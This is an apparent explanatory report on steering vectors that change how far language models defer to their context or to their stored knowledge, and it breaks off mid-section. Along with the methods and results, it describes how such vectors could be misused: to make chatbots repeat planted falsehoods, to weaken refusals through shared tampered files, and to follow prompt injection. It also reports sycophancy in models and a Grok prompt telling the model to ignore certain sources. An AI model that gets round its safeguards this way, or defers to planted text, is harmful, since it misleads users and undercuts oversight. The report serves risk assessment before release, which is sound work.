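# Misuse risks of releasing controls over how far a language model defers to its context

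## What a deference control is and who can use one

A deference control is an adjustment inside a language model that changes how far the model relies on the text it is given rather than on what it learned in training. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the past few years, researchers have found that adjusting a single number is enough to raise or lower this reliance in several smaller models. Developers of document-reading tools have good reasons to want such a control. It might also help someone mislead the users of those tools or weaken the safeguards trained into a model, so a team that finds one has to decide whether to publish it and in what form.

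A language model asked "What is the capital of France?" with no other context answers Paris. If the false sentence "The capital of France is London" comes before the question, an unadjusted model sometimes gives the answer from its training, Paris, and sometimes the one from the passage, London. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied many such conflicts and found a control they call a knob. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually answers London when the knob is set towards the passage and Paris when it is set the other way, even though the false sentence is still there. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar control in four model families, with mixed or hesitant answers at settings in between.

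### How the control works

The passage about London is part of the model's context, which is the text a model receives when it is used, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the results of tools such as web search. Paris comes from stored knowledge, which the model acquired in training and holds in its weights, the billions of fixed numbers that make it up. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge. Researchers call a disagreement between context and stored knowledge a knowledge conflict. Deference is the tendency to follow a source in the context over stored knowledge or trained behaviour.

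A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a model of this size, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each layer computes a result from the list and adds it back in, and this running list is called the residual stream. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier in the text, which is how the word London can reach the point where the model forms its answer. Minder and colleagues reasoned that a model facing a conflict has to do at least three things, in any order: retrieve the stored answer, find the answer in the passage, and choose which of them to give. A deference control acts on that choice.

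A list of a few thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and a change to the list moves the point in some direction. Many researchers hold that models represent some concepts as directions of this kind. If "go with the passage" is one of them, then pushing the activations along it should change which answer comes out. A steering vector is a list of numbers that does the pushing. In symbols,

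h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, which may be positive or negative. Lou and colleagues define v so that a positive α favours stored knowledge and a negative α favours context; at zero the model runs as it always did. The weights never change, and the effect ends when the addition stops.

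The knob in Llama works slightly differently. Minder and colleagues take out whatever the residual stream already holds along the direction and put a fixed amount in its place:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

Here u is the direction, scaled to length one, and c is the chosen setting. Addition shifts the model from wherever the prompt had left it, while replacement discards what the prompt had contributed along that direction. Under replacement, a written request to ignore the passage may therefore no longer work.

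*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists refusal, personality, factuality and uncertainty among the other behaviours that researchers have shifted with the same technique, and states that exactly why it works is unclear. Lou and colleagues present their direction as a useful way to influence the model's choice, and acknowledge that other parts of the model may also be involved.

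### Why people want one

Training models to defer more, or less, would not be enough, because the right amount of deference can change from one question to the next, even when the user and the text stay the same. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a user gives a model a newspaper opinion article and asks for its main argument. The model should stick to the text, however wrong it may be. If the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model should draw on knowledge from elsewhere, because an opinion piece can present a disputed claim as settled fact.

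Many commercial uses call for high deference. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents when a question is asked, and the model uses them to answer. A shop that changed its prices last week wants answers from the new list, even if the model learned different prices in training. Stored knowledge goes out of date, and a model that sticks to it can be badly wrong. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3, which had trained on data only through 2024, would not accept during early testing that the year was 2025. Its replies accused the tester, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, of trickery before it eventually accepted the correct date.

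Other tasks call for low deference. A model may need to resist false text, ignore an irrelevant document, or keep to its trained behaviour when a user tries to talk it into something else.

### Documents, opinions and orders

The word "context" covers material with very different levels of authority. A document offers evidence, and a model's deference to documents determines whether it repeats a web page's false claim that London is the capital of France. A user's opinion is usually weaker evidence and adds some social pressure. If a user says "I'm fairly sure it's London" without citing a source and the model agrees, it is showing sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth.

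Instructions, unlike factual claims, are not true or false, so whether a model should follow them depends on who has the authority to give them. A company that runs a homework helper, for example, may tell its model to give hints and never full answers. If a pupil then says "just tell me", the right response depends on whether the pupil's request outranks the company's rule. Developers use an order of precedence called the instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the system or the developer outrank those from users, which outrank text in documents and tool results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which every instruction carries a level of authority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces many safety and reliability problems to failures of this ranking. One is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions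 in a text that a model will read, to make it act against its user or operator.

One direction might govern all of these kinds of deference, or only one of them. Suppose a model buys parts for a workshop. It should accept a supplier's web page as evidence of what a bearing costs, but disregard a line on the same page that tells it to forward the customer's emails. A control that made the model both more likely to believe the page and more likely to obey it would be a hazard in any system that reads the web. Minder and colleagues left it to future work whether their knob influences instruction-following. Lou and colleagues tested their direction on rule-following tasks, long conversation histories and retrieved documents. But the rule-following tasks check whether a model keeps to a stated rule about, say, length or required content, and don't include conflicts between a user's rule and an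 operator's.

Someone can misuse a deference control by turning it too far in either direction. Too much deference makes the model repeat planted falsehoods as fact and perhaps obey planted commands, while too little makes it ignore corrections, recent documents and its operator's rules. Either change could also undo safeguards. A persistent user could get an overly deferential model to drop a refusal that the developer trained into its weights. A model with too little deference could ignore a safety rule that the operator put in the context, such as a ban on giving drug doses to children. So nobody can call either end of the scale safe without first measuring which kinds of deference a particular control changes.

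### Who might turn it, and with what access

An operator might want to deceive its own users. Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions from documents the company has picked. If the company sets deference high, the chatbot repeats false claims from those documents even when they contradict the model's stored knowledge. With deference set low, the chatbot's answers stay the same when a user pastes in an article that is inconvenient for the company.

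To do this with a steering vector, the operator needs access to the model's activations. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives complete access. A few hosted services also allow steering. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced its Ember service as the first hosted programming interface for work on model internals, with support for models such as Llama 3.3 70B. According to API Evangelist's catalogue entry *Goodfire*, the company is now incorporating that work into a platform called Silico. Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform, lets visitors inspect and steer models. Its demonstration with Anthropic limits the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama to make its responses less harmful and less sycophantic. The host of such a service decides which models and controls to offer and can withdraw them later, but nobody can withdraw a file that people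 have already downloaded. Prompt access alone, which is all that closed models usually offer, is not enough, and Lou and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

A deceptive operator can still get part of the effect of a deference control from a prompt. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a line in its standing instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. By his account the company intended no deception, but the episode shows how a prompt can lower a model's deference to one narrow set of sources, which is more selective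 than a general deference control. Users caught the line because xAI leaves those instructions open to inspection, whereas a steering vector would have left no text for them to find.

Developers' published rules only partly protect users here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles for the company's own products. Outside developers must follow OpenAI's usage policies, but OpenAI only encourages them to follow the principles.

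An outsider who can only plant text cannot adjust the control, but benefits when someone else has turned it up, perhaps for good reasons. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Pierre-Louis interviewed Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter who wrote an article on his personal website ranking himself first among technology journalists in a hot dog eating contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the result, and Germain found companies using the same trick on health and personal finance.

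Nobody had steered those models, so planted text evidently works without a deference control. Lowering deference might not have helped much, because the models presumably had no stored knowledge about a hot-dog contest among journalists that could conflict with the planted text. Germain expects AI answers to be good on subjects like Plato's main ideas, where countless sources agree, and poor on product recommendations or recent news. Planting text does not always work. A Business Insider reporter tried to take his title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks this was probably because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article debunking it.

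The supplier of a tampered file needs access to the model's weights to prepare it and other people to download and apply it, but does not need a chatbot or a popular website. A steering vector is a few thousand numbers, so it is easy to share, and nobody can tell what it does by looking at it. Someone could offer a file as a deference control for document analysis when it also changes another behaviour, such as refusal. An operator who applies the file may be honest and still pass the harm on to its users.

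### Two ethics statements and a lab's decision

Researchers who publish steering methods differ over how much to worry about misuse. In their ethics statement, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that language models can expose people to misinformation, present their work as a way to make models more transparent, and foresee "no particular ethical concerns". Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a related method in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*. It checks a model's activations for signs of undesirable text and edits the activations when it finds any, chiefly to make answers more truthful. They warn that adversaries could use it to "transform truthful outputs into misleading or false information".

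Neither statement cites an experiment on misuse. Nguyen and colleagues base their warning on the idea that an edit towards truth could also be reversed. By that reasoning, the knob is at least as open to misuse, since it is designed to turn both ways. Minder and colleagues give resistance to misinformation, and to attempts to override a model's built-in behaviour, as reasons for wanting low deference, which suggests that a high setting might weaken both kinds of resistance. They tested the knob on factual questions and simple arithmetic, where little is at stake, and they may have meant only that it adds no concern beyond those that language models already raise, but that claim would need to be checked against evidence.

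Suppose a lab has found a deference control for an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters. The lab wanted a tool for faithful document analysis, and the control works in both directions on questions like the one about France. The lab could publish only a paper describing the finding. It could also release the code that locates the direction, or the vector itself with a recommended strength, which anyone running the model could apply within minutes. The vector would help people who build document tools. It would also save a deceptive operator the work of finding the direction, although Minder and colleagues and Lou and colleagues have already released code for models of about this size. The lab has tested the control only on short factual questions, so it does not yet know whether the control makes the model agree more readily with users or changes whose instructions the model follows.

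## Measuring what the control does

A few answers about London and Paris are enough to show that a deference control exists, but not how often it works, whether it is equally strong in both directions, or what it damages. Researchers have obtained such controls in two main ways, and how to interpret a control's results depends on which was used.

### Learning the direction from instructions

Minder and colleagues first trained a model to follow or ignore its context on request. Each prompt had a false passage, a question, and an instruction such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". They paired every passage and question with both kinds of instruction, so the two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction. The passages and questions came from BaseFakepedia, which covers 23 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and product makers. Each question comes with a machine-written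 paragraph that supports a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, continuing its training until it usually obeyed the instruction.

To score the model they used a strict measure called pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) ÷ (all questions)

The correct answer is the stored one under "ignore the context" and the one in the passage under "only listen to the context". A model that always repeats the passage's answer gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of zero, because it never answers a question correctly under both instructions. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction has a pair accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same questions.

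Minder and colleagues next used activation patching to find where in the model the choice happens. In this technique, researchers run the model on both prompts of a pair, copy some of the internal results from one run into the other, and check whether the answer flips. Minder and colleagues copied the output of the attention parts at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Trying every combination of Llama's 32 layers would take more than four billion tests, so they used a search in which the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Copying from a block of five layers near the middle of the model was enough to flip the answer either way. The passage's answer became likely only in much later layers, which suggests that the middle layers determine which source to use and later layers bring in the matching answer.

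They then looked for a single direction, u, that carries the choice. They froze the model's weights and took the residual stream at the end of that block for two prompts with opposite instructions, a source prompt s and a target prompt t. For the target prompt they computed

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)hₜ + uuᵀhₛ

The matrix uuᵀ picks out the part of the activations that lies along u, and I − uuᵀ keeps everything else. The model therefore continues with the target prompt's activations, except that their position along u, a single number, comes from the source prompt. Minder and colleagues adjusted u to make the source prompt's answer as likely as possible after this swap. If swapping that number flips the answer, this is strong evidence that the number encodes the model's choice.

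Finally, they took the instruction out of the prompt and set the position by hand:

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h + cu

This is the replacement formula from the previous section in matrix form. The two values of c, one for following the passage and one for ignoring it, are the ones that worked best on a separate set of questions.

### Subtracting one average from another

Lou and colleagues skipped the training and compared a question on its own with the same question after a passage containing a false answer. They computed the direction using only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, both in the original wording and in four paraphrases, but answered with the false answer when the passage was there. That way they knew that the model had learned the fact and that the passage had overridden it.

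They ran the model on both kinds of prompt and averaged the residual stream at the last position, layer by layer. They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. They passed over the final layer where its difference seemed to reflect only the answer the model had already settled on. At the chosen layer they computed

v = (average without the passage) − (average with the passage)

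and steered by adding a multiple of it, h′ = h + αv. Since v points from "with" to "without", a positive α moves a prompt that contains a passage towards where it would have been with no passage. The whole procedure needs only ordinary runs of the model, and a single graphics card was enough for each of the four main models.

This simple method doesn't isolate the conflict, because a prompt with a false passage also differs from a bare question in other ways, such as its length and the presence of a passage. So v might partly represent the presence of any passage. Lou and colleagues checked this by making two more vectors, one from passages that support the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. All three vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 would mean the same direction.

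The two vectors' effects also overlap, much more when they steer towards stored knowledge than towards context. ParaConflict is a set of invented facts, such as a boxer's career in basketball, each with a paragraph of supporting detail. On this set, the original vector raised the use of stored knowledge from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the vector from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%, so most of the increase evidently does not depend on a conflict. For context, the original vector raised use from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the irrelevant-passage vector raised it only to 83.2%. Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction is more than general sensitivity to context, and the gaps between the two vectors support this. Still, an operator who turns the control towards stored knowledge to keep out false passages will probably also weaken the effect of true ones.

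### Setting a value and adding to one

The two formulas look alike but behave differently, and two dimensions are enough to see how. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let the activations for some prompt be h = (2, 1). The position of h along u is

u·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The part of h along u is therefore 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and what remains is (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that someone wants to set the position to −6. Replacement keeps the remainder and puts −6u = (−3.6, −4.8) in place of the old part:

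h′ = (0.8, −0.6) + (−3.6, −4.8) = (−2.8, −5.4)

Addition keeps all of h and adds the same −6u:

h′ = (2, 1) + (−3.6, −4.8) = (−1.6, −3.8)

This second result's position along u is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × (−3.8) = −4, which is 6 lower than the starting position of 2.

A second prompt might have activations (5, 5), perhaps because it includes an instruction to trust the passage. Their position along u is 7, and the remainder is again (0.8, −0.6). Replacement moves them to (−2.8, −5.4), the same point as for the first prompt. Addition moves them to (1.4, 0.2), whose position along u is 1. If the model switched sources at position zero, addition would have worked on the first prompt and failed on the second.

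Testing a replacement control at one setting reveals a good deal about that setting, because the control moves every prompt to the same point along u. An additive control needs tests on prompts that start at different points, because a strength that is too weak for one prompt may be too strong for another.

In both cases, the number is meaningful only for the model it belongs to. The averages determine the length of the vector v, so a strength of 1 can be a large push in one model and a small one in another. Minder and colleagues used values for Gemma more than fifteen times as large as those for Llama, and in Mistral the sign is reversed. Someone who copied a setting from one model to another could therefore increase deference when trying to reduce it.

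### How well the knob works

The fine-tuned Llama, which was trained to follow a written instruction, reached a pair accuracy of 95% when the prompt included that instruction. Steering the same model by changing one number in one layer, with no instruction in the prompt, reached 83%, so it recovered most of the instruction's effect.

The result on the ordinary instruct model, which Meta trained to follow instructions in general, matters more for a release because people download that version. Minder and colleagues had not fine-tuned this model on the task, yet the same direction gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what the written instruction achieved on the same model. So a prompt is not always a full substitute for the control. The result also suggests that the fine-tuning revealed a direction the model already had.

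The base model, which had learned only to continue text, scored 0% when steered without examples in the prompt. Minder and colleagues attribute this to its lack of instruction training. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering the base model worked better than steering the fine-tuned one. Steering had relatively little effect on a base model they had fine-tuned for the task, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

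They repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and found a direction in each, which again transferred to other versions of the same model. A vector made for one version may therefore work on other versions of that model, including some the releaser never tested, but a different model family needs its own vector.

There is also some evidence that the model uses this direction when nobody is steering it. The two instructions produced a larger separation along u in versions of Llama that did better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908, and the correlations for Gemma and Mistral were above 0.87. A correlation across a handful of versions would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results of setting the value by hand.

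The knob works best when the model can copy its answer straight from the passage. The models were generally worse at giving the context's answer when they had to work it out from a false premise. In one test set of small sums, for example, a model is asked for (5 + 1)/2 after reading that 5 = 9. It should answer 5 if it follows the context and 3 if it ignores the context. Minder and colleagues say that more work is needed on reasoning from false premises. A planted article may well rely on such reasoning, by supplying a false premise and leaving the reader to draw the conclusion.

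### A stronger pull in one direction

Pair accuracy combines the two directions, so it cannot show whether one is weaker. Lou and colleagues report them separately. Their main test set, NQ-Swap, consists of factual questions with passages in which the right answer has been replaced with a wrong one. They searched the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply for both answers. A reply counts as stored knowledge if it contains only the right answer, and as context if it contains only the wrong one. Replies with both or neither are counted as neither.

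| Model | Stored knowledge, unsteered | Stored knowledge, steered towards it | Context, unsteered | Context, steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

The same method produces very different controls in different models. Gemma's use of stored knowledge rises by 48 percentage points, while Llama's use of context rises by only 6. Llama, Gemma and Mistral all move further towards stored knowledge than towards context, although the difference is slight for Mistral. Qwen moves further towards context. On these figures, releasing the Llama vector would mainly let people make the model disregard passages in its context, while releasing the Qwen vector would mainly let them make the model rely on those passages.

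All four models moved further towards the source they had used less at the start. Having more room to move in that direction could be part of the reason, but it does not explain all of the difference. Llama initially failed to give a clear stored answer on 66.3% of questions, and steering reduced that share by about a third. It initially failed to give a clear context answer on 50.6% of questions, and steering reduced that share by about an eighth.

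Other work suggests the opposite. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, studied models that take in images and text and reason through many steps before answering. They found it far easier to reinforce the source a model already favoured than to make the model use the other source. The tasks are so different that both findings could be right. But a releaser who has measured the control's effect in one direction cannot infer its effect in the other from a general rule.

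Averages also hide questions on which the control has no effect. Lou and colleagues give the example of George V Coast, which is in Antarctica. After a passage that put it in Africa, the model answered "Africa", and kept doing so at every strength they list, including quite high ones. In other cases the steered model gave both answers, or a third.

### Controls built from other parts

Attention in each layer consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel, and some researchers adjust these instead of the residual stream. Earlier researchers sorted influential heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and switched off whichever kind they did not want. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these labels do not hold across different kinds of context. They identified the four strongest context heads in Gemma-2B using one-sentence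 false claims. Two of the four had the opposite effect when the false claim came in a longer, coherent paragraph.

Switching off more heads did not always have a larger effect. With a persuasive false paragraph in the context, the model gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

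Their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), deals with both problems. It uses only four examples to select heads that help across every kind of conflict tested. It then runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, and a second time with scaled copies of them added in. On persuasive paragraphs, this raised Gemma-2B's average accuracy in giving the true stored answer from 0.2% to 73.4%. The method can also strengthen reliance on context, and it raised average accuracy on tasks that call for following the context from 45.0% to 66.2%.

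A third kind of control uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. SpARE, from Zhao and colleagues, steers with the features linked to each source. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept SpARE's way of making vectors but chose the layers differently. On NQ-Swap with Llama3-8B, SpARE raised the use of context from 42.7% to 77.7%, and the new choice of layers brought it to 80.2%. Zhan, Liu and colleagues could test only this model because it was the only one with a suitable public autoencoder.

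Lou and colleagues also tried SpARE on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it raised the use of context only from 49.4% to 52.7%. So SpARE gained 35 points in one study and 3 in the other. The studies used different models, and Zhan and colleagues put worked examples before every question. Those examples may matter a great deal, because in the same comparison a method that relied on examples in the prompt, with no change to the activations, reached 73.4%. A high figure for a control may therefore come more from the prompt than from the vector.

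The weakest results come from a study of programming. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that a Python function or operator no longer existed, and checked whether the models kept using it. They also tested false statements about capitals and Olympic champions. To build their steering vector, they start from a difference of averages, as Lou and colleagues do, and keep only the part that lies along a direction learned by a simple classifier that predicts which source an answer will come from.

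Bae and colleagues count a success when steering switches an answer to the intended source that was not already following it. Overall success rates ranged from 0% to 23.1%. In the largest model, a vector made from the factual questions and applied to programming succeeded 12.6% of the time. The paper's abstract describes that figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but its results list it as the success rate itself. They added or subtracted the vector at one fixed size, so a larger one might have succeeded more often.

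Their study also shows that the results depend heavily on the fact in question. When given a false answer in one plain sentence, the 8-billion-parameter model adopted it less than 1% of the time for capitals and about 77% of the time for Olympic champions. Steering towards context then switched only 1% of the remaining answers about capitals, but 24% of those about champions. This fits the finding of Tang and colleagues that an existing tendency is easier to strengthen than to reverse. However, the 24% figure rests on few prompts because most answers about champions already followed the context. Questions about capitals are convenient for a demonstration but a poor guide to the obscure subjects on which false documents are most effective.

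### Damage when nothing conflicts

An operator who leaves a control switched on will apply it to many prompts that contain no falsehood. Lou and colleagues measured the effect on such prompts, using only questions that the model had answered correctly without steering, so baseline accuracy was 100%. Steering reduced accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the test set and the direction.

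| Test set | Steered towards stored knowledge | Steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 88.8% | 91.7% |

Pushing the model towards stored knowledge did more harm on three of the four sets, even though the answers the model lost had come from stored knowledge. The way Lou and colleagues built the vector may explain this. It moves activations from where they are with a passage to where they are without one. If a prompt has no passage, its activations are already there, so the push may carry them beyond the model's normal range. They do not name the model behind these figures, so another lab cannot assume it would see similar losses.

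Li and colleagues found no such damage on average. When they set their method to favour stored knowledge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on questions without a conflict rose from 78.1% to 79.1%. But the model initially got some of these questions wrong, so newly correct answers could have offset newly wrong ones. On a set where the model starts at 100%, only losses can appear. To measure both gains and losses, a releaser would have to count the answers that steering corrects separately from those it makes wrong.

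Strong steering can also make some outputs impossible to score. On MacNoise, a set of questions with altered retrieved passages, Lou and colleagues counted 1,047 valid outputs from Llama without steering. When they steered it towards its stored knowledge, they counted 749 at their chosen strength and 159 at the highest strength they tried. They do not explain what made an output invalid.

When fewer outputs are valid, the percentage of answers drawn from stored knowledge can rise even if their number falls. On CounterFact, a set of single altered facts, Llama's use of stored knowledge rose from 36.1% to 48.1% while valid outputs fell from 2,160 to 1,565. If those percentages are shares of the valid outputs, the number of answers from stored knowledge fell from about 780 to about 750. On ParaConflict almost all outputs stayed valid, so the large gain there holds whether the percentages are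 shares of valid outputs or of all outputs.

These drawbacks are a bigger problem for an honest operator than for a deceptive one. A document tool that runs the control on every question will lose some correct answers every day. A deceptive operator who wants to protect one false claim can switch the control on only for questions about that claim.

### Measurements to make before a release

The lab from the previous section should first report the two directions separately, at several strengths. It should also report the share of replies that contain both answers, neither, or nothing usable. A single success rate would not show the difference between a control like Gemma's and one like Llama's.

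Measuring the control's effect requires several test sets, because a single one can overstate or understate it. Lou and colleagues made a vector from NQ-Swap and applied it to other test sets without adjustment. In Llama, it raised the use of stored knowledge from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. In Gemma, the same procedure raised it from 48.0% to 76.8% on CounterFact. A lab that had tested only Llama on CounterFact might have decided that its control was too weak to worry about. At least one test set should involve longer tasks, such as programming or reasoning from a false premise, since these have the least evidence. Lou and colleagues report gains on rule-following tasks, but most are small.

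The lab should also check that the vector's direction matters, because any large enough change to a model's activations will alter some answers. Lou and colleagues compared their vector with what they call a random split, repeated ten times at the same strength, and found that the random split moved the NQ-Swap rates by no more than 1.5 points. That is reassuring, but the name suggests that they divided a pool of activations at random and subtracted one half's average from the other's. Those averages would be nearly equal, so unless the researchers rescaled the difference, the random vector would be much shorter than the real one and would do little whatever its direction. Fairer comparisons would be a random vector of the same length as the real one and a vector made from irrelevant passages, which came much closer to matching the real vector's effect.

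Someone planning misuse will look for the setting that works best for them, which may not be the one the releaser recommends. When Lou and colleagues added the vector at a different point within the chosen layer, Mistral's use of context rose from 60.2% in their main results to 71.1%. Adding it at a different position in the text raised Llama's use of stored knowledge from 56.8% to 65.6%. Neither change helped every model, and the first nearly eliminated the effect on stored knowledge in Gemma. Still, a releaser estimating harm should search for the strongest version of the control and report that too.

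The same report should also give the model's accuracy when the context doesn't conflict with what it learned in training, for both directions of the control and at every recommended strength. Publishing the raw outputs of all these tests would help others check the results. Lou and colleagues give 60.0% in one place and 72.4% in another for what appears to be the same test of Llama on MacNoise, and readers can't tell from the totals which figure to use.

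The largest gap in the evidence is model size. Minder and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues plot results for four larger models and see the same trend in most of them, but don't give the numbers. Results from smaller models show no clear pattern to extrapolate. In the study by Bae and colleagues, steering became less successful on one set of programming tasks as model size increased, but more successful on Olympic champions. If the lab publishes only a vector, testing it on the models that can use it may be enough. If it publishes the method, others will try it on much larger models, so the lab should test it on at least one of them first.

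## Checking whether it also shifts deference to users and instructions

A control made from factual passages might also make a model give in more easily to persistent users, or follow instructions in text that it should only read. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Lou and colleagues tested for either effect, so most of the evidence comes from studies that made separate controls for deference to users or to instructions.

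In one study, a control over deference to documents had wider effects than intended. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to favour passages that contradict their stored knowledge. The steered models stayed fluent, kept their scores on general tests and still answered well when there was no passage, but they became more likely to use irrelevant or misleading passages. Most earlier steering studies would have missed this because they checked only fluency or general ability and never tried hostile inputs.

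### Giving in to users

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether a model has one tendency to give in to users or several. In their factual conversations, a user makes a false claim and the model corrects it. In their opinion conversations, a user states a strong view and the model stays neutral. In both, the user then pushes back. For each type, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activations of replies that held firm from the average for replies that gave in, much as Lou and colleagues did with passages. They then steered each type of conversation with both vectors.

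The answer depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other type of conversation as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. On factual claims, the factual vector changed the rate by 22 points and the opinion vector by 11. Because even these similar behaviours share a direction in one model but not the other, a lab cannot assume that its findings about spillover in one model hold for the next.

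A control could still affect sycophancy even if it is nearly at right angles to a known sycophancy vector, so a lab that compares the two and tests no further could miss the effect. In the Llama result, a vector at almost a right angle to the one made for the task still had a sizeable effect of 19 points.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger example, in which vectors made without any data on sycophancy still reduced it. The study took other researchers' vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge and tested them on questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion. It measured how far each vector lowered the model's preference for the answer that matched the user's opinion. The three best-suited roles averaged 68% of the effect of a purpose-made sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although no role vector had a cosine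 similarity above 0.17 with the purpose-made one. In Qwen, part of the effect may come from any push of that size, because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy.

### Testing both sides of a question

Suppose a model agrees with 40 of 100 false statements from users and 90 of 100 true ones. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy cuts agreement with the false statements to 10. If the model still agrees with 88 of the true statements, the vector works as claimed. If it now agrees with only 60, agreement has fallen by 30 for both kinds of statement, so the model is no better at telling true from false and just disagrees more often. A test that uses only false statements gives the same result in both cases.

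Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran such a test on Llama-3-8B, using 25 topics with two opposing statements each, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", or preferring cats and preferring dogs. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and asked whether it agreed with a statement. To get the steering vector, Buchan subtracted the model's average activations before it agreed from its average activations before it disagreed.

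On seven topics, the model agreed an average of 93% of the time with whichever side the user took. Steering reduced that agreement by 89%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements of settled fact by 14%, from a starting level of 96%, so the vector had made the model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. Testing only false statements would not have revealed this, because the model already agreed with fewer than 6% of the plainly false ones, which left almost no room for a drop.

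The gap between 89% and 14% shows that the vector does more than make the model answer no. A random vector produced a gap of only 7 points on a subset of the statements. But how much agreement with true statements fell also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Buchan removed the friendly role and steered at half the strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. With the friendly role in place, steering at the same strength reduced it by only 3%.

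Testing both sides is useful for opinions too, because agreement with one side alone can look like flattery. The model agreed 90% of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with a user who said the reverse, so its answer didn't depend on the user's opinion.

Other researchers report cleaner separation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B. When a user kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic agreement vector made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, 13 times the effect of the genuine agreement vector. Neither vector changed how much the model praised the user. Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen on eight true and eight false claims, and it gave the correct fact every time when steered towards Skeptic or Judge.

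The way each group made its vectors probably explains much of the conflict between their results. Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, whether or not the user was right, so the vector was bound to pick up agreement in general. The separate vectors for Qwen3-30B came from examples that distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. Sixteen claims are also too few to rule out a loss of the size Buchan found.

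### Two models with no usable direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, searched for a direction for giving in but found none strong enough to use. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in one of four scripted ways. When their first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time.

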